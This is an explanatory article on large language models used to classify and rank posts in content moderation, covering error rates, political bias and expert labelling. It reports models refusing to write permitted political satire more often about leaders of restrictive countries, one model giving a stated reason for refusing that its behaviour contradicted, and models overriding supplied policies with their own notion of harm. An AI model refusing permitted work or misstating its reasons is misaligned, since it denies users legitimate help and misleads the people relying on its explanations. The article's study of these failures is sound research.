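# Bias and accuracy of language-model classifiers in content moderation and ranking

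## What a language-model classifier does on a platform

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do with them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software has long made many of the first decisions. Platforms are now giving a growing share of this work to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM classifier is an LLM used to give a post a label, such as "harassment" or "no violation", or a score, such as the probability that the post breaks a rule. Platforms can use either one to decide which posts to take down. They can also use scores for ranking, which means choosing the order in which posts appear in a person's feed.

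Classifiers and human reviewers apply a written policy, and these policies have become long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words for the social network Bluesky, 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Most of Meta's text is detailed enforcement instructions.

### From upload to outcome

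When someone uploads a post to Facebook, software acts on it directly if it matches, or nearly matches, something Meta has already found to break a rule. Otherwise, machine-learning models predict whether it is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate enforcement system then uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it, send it to a person or leave it alone. Demotion, or downranking, means showing a post lower in feeds or to fewer people.

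That description predates the current models, but prediction and action are still separate steps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes how this works with an LLM. The model receives a prompt containing an instruction, the policy and the post. In the paper's sample prompt, the post comes with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and the model has to answer a question about each policy before it gives a final true or false. The platform then acts if the probability the model assigns to "violation" is above a threshold. Staff choose the threshold using a set of labelled posts, according to which mistakes they most want to avoid, so they can make moderation stricter or more lenient without changing the model.

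Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the label before the model prints it. Thresholds are of little use with such scores. Liu and colleagues got a more useful spread of scores by running the model several times on the same post and averaging the results.

People review the posts that the software cannot settle. Meta's *How review teams work* gives two examples: bullying, since whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other, and racial slurs, which one person may use as an attack and another as a form of self-empowerment. Reviewers work through queues and can pass hard cases to specialists. Software also sets the order in which they review posts. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, posts that could lead to offline harm, such as those about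 terrorism or suicide, come first, along with rule-breaking posts that are spreading fast. A user's report does not guarantee human review, because Meta lets its technology act, or decline to act, automatically on reported posts it can analyse.

Platforms remove some posts without any person reviewing them. The European Union keeps a public database in which platforms give reasons for their moderation decisions. One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), concerns a post that TikTok removed in May 2026 under its rule on harassment and bullying. TikTok stated that it had used automated measures both to detect the violation and to make the decision. "Automated measures" covers any kind of software, so the entry doesn't show whether a language model was involved.

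### Reading a rule instead of learning it from examples

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build the older kind of classifier. They gather thousands of posts, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model on the result. The model isn't given the policy itself, so it learns what counts as unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the platform changes the policy, developers have to retrain the classifier, and the old labels may no longer be correct. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), writing from the audio platform Spotify, note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling existing data after a revision is often impractical.

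An LLM classifier reads the policy and the post together each time it makes a decision. If the platform edits a sentence of the policy, the model judges the next post under the new wording. OpenAI does this with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it uses to check the output of its own models. OpenAI often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks, which takes less time than retraining would.

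Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy in varying amounts of detail. With only the names and short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. The models may still not draw on the whole text. When asked for the passages behind each of its decisions on a thousand posts, the open model Gemma 4 cited only half of the 177 rules, though some of the others may not have applied to any post in the set.

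Prompts are easy to edit, but their wording can affect decisions in unintended ways. Palla and colleagues point out that individual labelling mistakes tend to average out in a large training set, whereas a prompt has to express the whole intent of the policy by itself. They review earlier experiments in which models responded to differences no human reviewer would care about, such as bullet points in place of paragraphs, capital letters or extra spaces. *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise notes that a small change of wording between versions of a policy can alter the decision on an unchanged post. Majumdar and colleagues found more stability, with 95 to 96 percent of a model's decisions staying the same as the amount of policy text varied. But fewer than 3 percent of ordinary Bluesky posts break a rule, so changes to 4 or 5 percent of decisions could matter a good deal.

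Reading a long policy with every post is also slow. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images per minute when given Bluesky's full policy. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months of 2025, and keeping up at that speed would take about fifty copies of their set-up running nonstop, on a platform much smaller than Facebook. OpenAI deals with the problem by using small, fast classifiers to pick out material that touches on sensitive areas such as self-harm, then running the slower reasoning model only on that material. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Classifiers of this older kind therefore remain in use, often as a first stage before the newer models.

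### Three forms in use

The simplest LLM classifier is a general-purpose model with a prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this way, along with models that anyone can download and run. A prompt can contain past decisions instead of rules. For the best models, ten typical examples per label worked about as well as the written policy, but Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower with the examples.

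Other classifiers start from a general model that a developer has tuned for moderation, and how well they work depends heavily on what the developer tuned them to do. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own fixed list of harms, and when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, it did worse than the general model Meta had built it from. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released for download in October 2025, to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model had to apply several policies to a text at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger tuned model succeeded 46 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the same model before tuning. A platform can also tune a model on its own decisions. Liu and colleagues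 did so by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. With this method, a few hundred expert-labelled examples often worked as well as tens of thousands used in conventional training.

A platform can also send posts to an outside vendor that labels them. Bluesky's moderation service mainly applies nine labels. Six, covering sexual content, nudity, graphic media and self-harm, are applied automatically through the company Hive. Human moderators assign the other three: rude, intolerance and threat. Vendors' services don't necessarily use the new kind of language model. OpenAI describes the classifiers in its Moderation API as traditional ones, trained under pre-defined policies. A platform that relies on their labels also adopts the definitions in those policies.

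### The two kinds of error

Evaluating any of these systems requires reference labels, which are human labels to compare with the classifier's. A false positive is a post that the classifier flags but that breaks no rule according to the reference label. A false negative is a post that the classifier passes but that breaks a rule according to the reference label. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags.

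All of these measures depend on, or need to be read alongside, the base rate, which is the share of all posts that break the rule and is usually low. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. On that sample, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right more than 97 percent of the time, so the percentage of correct decisions is close to useless. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Everything it flagged broke a rule, but it missed almost nine in ten of the posts that did. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67.

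When the base rate of unsafe posts is low, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it rarely flags a rule-abiding post. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong, yet its figures imply that it wrongly flagged only 3 or 4 percent of the rule-abiding posts. There were so many of these posts that even this small share outnumbered all the unsafe ones. Shieldstral, a model tuned to accept different policies, caught nearly every unsafe post in the sample, but it did so by flagging a third of all posts. These figures are rough because the sample contained fewer than thirty unsafe posts, so a single post moves recall by about four percentage points, and because the researchers produced the reference labels themselves, without expert moderators.

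For some rules, the base rate is much lower still. Meta's *Prevalence metric* uses the example of terrorist propaganda making up at most 4 in every 10,000 views. Meta counts views because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. On a platform of Meta's size, either kind of error can number in the millions.

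The false positive rate also varies with who is posting, which an average over all users can hide. Majumdar and colleagues tested four main models with the full policy, and none of them flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news outlets, universities, government bodies and similar organisations.

### How far deployment has gone

In May 2025, the public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report that Meta had begun to see language models do better than people in some policy areas. Meta was using them to screen out of human review posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule. This spared reviewers some work without giving the models much power to remove posts.

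In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over "the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only after it had consistently done better than existing methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools use large language models. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The rules would not change, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

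The shift then went faster than "the next few years" might suggest. By June, the *Financial Times* reported, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) relays these figures, along with Meta's claim that its models make fewer errors than its reviewers. The half is a share of the review requests that had gone to people, not of all moderation decisions. Older classifiers had been screening posts for years, but now a language model often does the reviewer's job as well.

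heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds, from the same report, that Meta had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and that it had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Some employees thought the change was coming too quickly. In November staff told the *Guardian* that the systems handled nuance badly, particularly outside English, and that some of the remaining human teams had shrunk by a third or a half; Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their account and Meta's denial.

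Evidence from other platforms is thinner. Pinterest uses language models both to moderate and to measure moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has an LLM label samples of posts to estimate what fraction of views go to content that breaks a policy. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) presents a second system, which checks moderation decisions against posts labelled by subject experts. In its *Terms of Service Report* for late 2025, TikTok attributes most of its enforcement to proactive work by automated technology and human moderators, without separating language models from other software.

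### When the rule is a value judgement

Aswad, Carozza and the other co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, welcomed much of the March plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. But they also worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". That worry has some force even though people write the policy the model applies, because a policy can leave room for more than one honest reading.

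Majumdar and colleagues found that two models with the same policy in their prompts gave different labels to a post containing a crude sexual insult to Christ. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance, as an attack on Christians, and Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude, as coarse language. Two of the researchers then chose the better decision in each case where the models had differed. Their agreement was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The annotators had reached 0.81 on the original question of whether posts were unsafe, and under which label.

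For hard posts, there may be no settled answer to compare a model with, only the answers of particular people. A classifier can match those answers closely and still reproduce those people's leanings in millions of decisions. It can also differ from them in a way that some users would call fairer. This leaves open what "accurate" and "biased" can mean when the rule itself is a value judgement.

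## Where value judgements enter the labels

Whether a model labels a post "hateful" depends on choices that its developer and the platform make. The developer chooses the text the model learns from and the behaviour that training rewards. The platform chooses the model, writes the policy and picks any examples that go into the prompt. Each of these choices can introduce a political or moral leaning, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

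### Pretraining text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Few developers release this text, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three model families whose data is public: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two other LLMs sort random samples of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Around 5 percent of the pretraining documents had a political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because when tested on news articles labelled by people, the sorting models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones.

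The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare three days a week. They presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training documents (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

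That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation is based on only eight points. The pretraining collections were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably have matched another model's data nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that they have shown an association, not a cause. They also measured the opinions models expressed, which may not carry over to the labels models give to posts.

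In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for partisanship inside Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model. Each of the model's 32 layers turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and fitted a simple statistical predictor, called a probe, to the numbers at each layer. At layer 18, Tam found a direction that separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, which means that, given one tweet from each party, the probe would rank them correctly about 94 or 95 times in 100. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time.

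Tam concludes that the model holds more partisan information than its answers reveal. Part of the gap may arise because the probe learned from labelled tweets and the model had none to learn from. The two figures also measure different things. But a further experiment showed that the direction affects what the model writes. Tam pushed the numbers at layer 18 towards one party or the other while the model completed 150 prompts. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed left, and with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. The effect was uneven. The completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal in both cases, and the advice on buying a car showed no partisan shift.

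Tam did not test moderation, but a classifier built on such a model could infer the author's party from a post in the same way. Only direct tests, such as adding party cues or persona prompts, can show whether that inference changes the label.

### Human feedback and safety training

After pretraining, developers train the model on sample conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Ceron and colleagues also examined this data for OLMo 3. Less than 3 percent of it was political, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to one in the sample conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data. However, the model's positions already correlated with its data at 0.91 before this stage, and training on the conversations raised the correlation only to 0.96.

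Many developers also use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences and scores the main model's answers during training. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models inherit biases from the models they are built on. A bias that appears after training on human feedback therefore may not have come from the people who gave that feedback.

Safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, can make it react to words instead of meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found that the scorer from an earlier training method often gave high harm scores to harmless text containing sensitive words. The paper proposes a rival scorer, so its authors had a reason to look for faults. Still, a moderation classifier with this fault would tend to wrongly flag posts by people who report abuse or quote it to condemn it.

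Training a model specifically for moderation brings in the judgement of whoever supplies the correct answers. OpenAI began building its internal Safety Reasoner by rewarding a model for matching human experts on policy-labelling tasks. This teaches the model to apply a policy, but the model may also learn how those particular experts settle ambiguous cases.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. The Board asked them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14 percent of the requests when the target was in one of five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, such as Chile or the United Kingdom. They refused 34 percent when it was in one of five countries that enforce laws against such criticism, such as China or Thailand. The Board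 sent every request from Australia, so the user was not subject to those laws. The difference in refusal rates could have arisen at any stage of the models' development.

This test measured refusals to write political criticism, not labelling. A model that refuses to write a flyer attacking a king may still correctly label someone else's flyer as breaking no rule. The Board could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30 percent of the others.

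Some refusals from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the explanation that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it wrote the flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. A platform therefore can't assume that a classifier's stated reason for a label is what produced it.

### The wording of the policy

Palla and colleagues use the term "policy-as-prompt" for putting the moderation policy into the model's instructions. A vague word in the policy then leaves a decision to the model.

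Some developers build models to classify content under a policy that the platform supplies, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI tells platforms to provide their own categories, definitions and thresholds. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar model that takes a list of policies and chooses, for each one, whether to reason in writing before it answers. Its developers had not fully tested it on poorly specified policies, which leave the most for the model to decide. Platforms can also adopt ready-made safety policies, such as those OpenAI released with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. A platform that uses these with gpt-oss-safeguard gets both the policy and the model that applies it from OpenAI.

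Policies differ in how much they settle in advance. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) use the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fixes the outcome beforehand. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the decision to whoever enforces it. Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's hate-speech policy moved from standards towards rules, at least until 2025, while enforcement by LLMs moved towards standards. The model responds to the context of each post and in effect applies a vast number of tiny rules that nobody wrote, which they call "rules by the millions". Their argument is a legal one, but experiments give it some support.

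Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several wordings and formats and had it label 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, which moderators had already labelled. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points and least accurate with a wordy one. With two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, it was about 79 percent accurate each time but labelled some requests differently. A platform that tracked only accuracy would not notice that an edit had changed which users it penalised. Palla and colleagues also point out that when a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the policy's wording or the model's reading of it was at fault.

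They also worry that if models handle simple, structured rules best, policy writers may come to prefer such rules even where a subject needs exceptions and context.

### The examples in the prompt

A platform can add sample posts with their correct labels to a rule's definition. These examples settle questions that the definition leaves open, such as whether a ban on dehumanising language covers calling a politician a snake, so whoever picks them is making policy. If every example of a violation attacks the same group, the model may apply the rule mainly to attacks on that group.

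There is less direct evidence about the effect of examples. Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to their policy in stages and found that accuracy rose on average, though the effect varied between categories. Because they added both, the result does not show how much the examples contributed. They also did not test whether politically one-sided examples bias the labels. But Majumdar and colleagues found that examples can replace the written policy with the best models, so examples need the same scrutiny as the policy.

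### The choice of model

Two models can apply the same rule with very different strictness. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models a rule under which a text is unsafe only if it offers practical guidance or imitable detail for doing harm. On a collection of sensitive social-media posts, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 99 percent of the violations, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 20 percent. But the first pair flagged far too much and classified only about 80 percent of all posts correctly, compared with 97 or 98 percent for the second pair. Switching between these models would change a platform's policy in practice, even if its written rule stayed the same.

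Even upgrading to a newer version of the same model can change which harms are caught. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrail models, which screen text for harm, and found that newer versions within a series covered more kinds of risk but could get worse at detecting the common ones. Meta's move from Gemini to its own Muse Spark is therefore a policy decision as well as a technical one, even though the company has said its rules will stay the same.

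### The written rule and the model's own notion of harm

All this matters less if models faithfully apply whatever rule they receive. Zhang and colleagues designed their study to find out. They wrote three criteria, each of which makes a text unsafe for a different reason:

- **Appearance:** offensive or sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- **Intention:** the author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
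- **Demonstration:** the text contains usable instructions or details specific enough to imitate.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion. It is safe under the demonstration criterion because it contains no instructions. Llama labelled it unsafe under both.

The researchers needed reference labels for tens of thousands of texts, so they had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without showing it the criteria. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text was labelled unsafe under intention if its harmful theme and the author's support for it both scored above 3, and the support score exceeded the score for critical or neutral distance by more than 2.

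The most telling measure uses only texts for which two criteria require different labels, and counts how often a model gets both right. A model that ignored the criterion and gave the same answer each time would score zero. Flipping a coin for each answer would score 25 percent. For intention and demonstration, the results of Zhang and colleagues were:

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
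|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

ToxicChat consists of conversations between users and a chatbot, so it is less like a social-media feed than Civil Comments or X-Sensitive are. On its original, broader labels, the same four models were right 90 to 94 percent of the time. A model can therefore score well on a standard test and still fail to tell one rule from another. The criteria did have some effect on the models' answers, since the best result was 86 percent when one of the two criteria was appearance.

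Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. Five people labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority view matched the formulas 98 percent of the time for demonstration but 84 percent for intention. On intention, any two of them agreed 71 percent of the time. The sample deliberately included many texts on which those two criteria conflict, so doubtful labels probably don't explain scores as low as 6 percent. Newer models may well do better, since all four in the study are at least a generation old.

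Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a rule in a supplied list, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did in 64 percent of cases for the small model Qwen3-4B, 82 percent when that model reasoned in writing first, and 36 percent for DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard-8B's failure was surprising because its developers had built it to apply policies written by users, and *DynaGuard* (2025) criticises older safety models for adapting badly to custom rules. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

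When Li and colleagues removed the entire policy, the models mostly answered "safe". So the policy affects the verdict, but a model may treat it as a general warning to look for harm instead of a list of specific prohibitions. This evidence comes from small models, and Li and colleagues were introducing a competitor to them.

Language models have particular trouble applying rules that permit offensive speech. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on texts judged under four sets of rules, each of which allowed anything it did not forbid. The rules for comments on a news livestream forbade hatred based on nationality, but those for an esports chat did not, so the same comment could violate one set and be acceptable under the other. The models often failed to change their judgements to fit the rules, especially when the rules allowed something that models are trained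 for safety to treat as harmful. A committee of three LLMs supplied most of the reference labels, and people decided only when all three disagreed, so the labels may reflect some of the same tendencies that the study was testing for.

Models may also depart from a platform's definition when the label is a familiar word. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, gave models altered definitions of labels, or swapped one label's definition for another's. The models often kept to their own understanding of the label, particularly in general tasks, while definitions helped more in specialised ones. If a platform defines "hate" in an unusual way, a model will therefore probably still apply the ordinary meaning in some cases. Describing the forbidden conduct without using the word may work better.

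### One post under three rules

Suppose someone posts: "Migrants are parasites. Stop paying them benefits." The platform could put any of three instructions in the prompt.

| Instruction | Label it calls for | What the platform has decided | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all dehumanising comparisons | Violation | No political point excuses such a comparison | Whether "parasites" is one |
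| The same ban, except in debate about immigration | No violation, if the post counts as debate | Open argument about immigration outweighs the insult to migrants | What counts as debate |
| Is this hateful? | None in particular | To rely on the model's judgement | Nearly everything |

Under the first instruction, the model needs to add little judgement of its own, because calling people parasites is a standard example of dehumanising language. But the word "all" means the instruction also covers "landlords are leeches". If the model flagged the post about migrants but not the one about landlords, it would be adding its own judgement about which groups deserve protection. The platform might agree with that judgement, but the policy doesn't include it.

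The exemption in the second instruction is a political choice that many people would object to, but it is the platform's to make. The post's demand about benefits is a good reason to count it as part of the debate. If the model flags the post anyway, it may have interpreted "debate" as excluding insults, which the wording allows, or it may have applied its own notion of harm despite the exemption. The platform can test this by adding a sentence saying that exempt posts may contain insults. If the model still flags the post, it is applying its own notion of harm. However, deciding what counts as debate may take more than clearer wording. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that such questions also need deliberation, appeals and an understanding of the community's values.

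With the bare question, the model has to decide what "hateful" means, whether migrants count as a protected group, and whether the demand about benefits matters. Its answer will reflect its training, and another model could answer differently even if both followed their instructions.

Many models would probably flag the post under both the first instruction and the third. A correct label under the strict ban is therefore poor evidence that the model applied the ban, because its default standard for harm would have produced the same label. Posts that a policy permits but many people find offensive are a better test, and a platform needs to include enough of them when it checks its classifier.

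## Building a set of expert labels

Before a platform can test a classifier, it has to decide what the right answers are. It writes a codebook, chooses annotators, draws a sample of posts and has the annotators label them independently. It then settles the disagreements that have a right answer, a step called adjudication, and stores each annotator's label alongside the final one. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a fault in the classifier or hide a real one.

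### The codebook

A codebook turns the policy into instructions for annotators. It defines each label, lists the exceptions, and gives examples that fall just inside and just outside the rule. Its wording depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply one written rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. A platform that wants to know whether a classifier applies its policy needs prescriptive labels.

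Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement within each group using Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labelers. Agreement was 0.20 among people who said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, 0.15 among people given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among people given detailed guidelines. The short definition therefore did not improve agreement. High agreement also doesn't show that labelers endorse a rule, because people can apply a rule consistently and still think it is a bad one.

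Even a long codebook has gaps, and a trial run helps to find them. Before labelling the real sample, annotators for *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) worked through practice batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

### Who should do the labelling

Policy staff know the rule, its exceptions and how the company has decided similar cases, so they are the obvious choice for testing whether a classifier applies the policy as the platform intends. Pinterest has its policy experts label the posts that an LLM must get right before the company relies on it for a new measurement. But policy staff share their company's reading of the policy, so their labels can't reveal a problem with that reading. They may also miss slang or history that the policy doesn't mention.

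Scholars of a subject can supply some of that knowledge. At Sciences Po in Paris, Forster, Quintino Gouveia and colleagues relabelled 500 posts that crowd workers had labelled for an earlier dataset. One post, discussed in their *Qualitative analysis*, complained that the 2017 white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville had not had its "intended impact" and used a far-right slur for Black victims of police violence. Three crowd workers had labelled it normal, but both student annotators recognised the references and labelled it hate speech. The students labelled another post normal even though it contained antisemitic and anti-Latino slurs, which they may not have known. Scholars may also prefer their own field's definition of hate speech to the platform's.

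Members of the group a post is about often read it differently from outsiders. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) asked 828 Americans whether posts would be toxic to the group they mentioned. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but in posts about Asians they more often missed harm that members saw. A platform therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

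Group members also disagree with each other, so one or two of them cannot speak for the whole group. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people judged posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement was low, with an alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. The annotators had no training and often could not tell who had written a post, so a good codebook and more context might have raised agreement. But interviews suggested that some of the disagreement came from their different experiences of the words.

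Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, and a platform can recruit them from across the political spectrum to find out how the public divides over a post. They are less suited to applying a long policy, and they often lack context. Chance and colleagues cite an earlier finding that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both groups had training. Users of existing datasets often can't tell who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported no annotator demographics, and only three reported political leanings.

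### How beliefs change the labels

Annotators' political leanings matter. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 American crowd workers rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated posts prejudiced against Black people as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). The participants' race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59.

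In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. They also judged swearing more harshly in the first study. Overall, conservatives were more lenient than liberals on some posts and stricter on others. Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their opinions without giving them a detailed rule, so the results show what happens when a policy leaves the decision to the annotator. A good codebook would probably shrink these differences.

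The later *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studied posts about US elections and found that annotators' ideology was most strongly associated with use of the label "speculation", followed by "hate speech". Republicans applied the hate-speech label more than other groups did, so the direction of the difference seems to depend on the posts.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) re-examined four datasets, including one from Sap and colleagues. Annotators' gender and race consistently helped explain why they split into opposing camps over a post. The differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people. But in the two datasets with only about five labels per post, some splits remained no matter how the researchers grouped the annotators. The researchers estimate that reliably attributing a split takes up to about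 20 annotators per post. Few platforms would pay for that many labels on every post, but they could for a smaller set of contested posts.

Political and sensitive posts need more than one type of annotator. Policy staff could reasonably write the codebook and settle disagreements, while scholars and group members label posts in the areas they know and people of differing politics label the political posts. Sap and colleagues did something similar in their second study, giving each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

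### Drawing the sample

A random sample is representative of the platform, but it wastes labels when violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues sampled 240,000 tweets at random from a single day and collected three labels for each. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya contained only about 40 hateful ones, too few to estimate recall precisely.

Labelling only the posts that the classifier flags is cheaper and is enough to measure precision, but it gives no information about the violations the classifier missed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a keyword filter on about 1.7 million news comments that people had already labelled. Of the comments the filter removed, 58 percent were toxic. It missed two-thirds of all the toxic comments, which could be measured only because the comments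 it left up were labelled too.

The usual solution is to sample risky posts more heavily, keep some of the others, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose a platform has a million posts, sorts them by a classifier's score and has people label 500 from each pile:

| Score | Posts | Labelled | Break the rule | Estimated total in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 4,000 |
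| Low | 990,000 | 500 | 2 | 3,960 |

About 20 percent of the labelled posts break the rule, because the sample over-represents high-scoring posts. Each labelled post in the high pile stands for 20 posts, and each one in the low pile stands for 1,980. With those weights, the estimated base rate is 0.8 percent. If the platform acts on the high pile, its estimated recall is about 50 percent. One more violation among the 500 labelled low-scoring posts would reduce that estimate to 40 percent, so the platform should use more of its labels on the low pile.

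Wei and colleagues recommend using more than two piles and labelling a few posts from each to see where further labels would help most. In their simulation, the best version needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels and every pile contributes to the sample.

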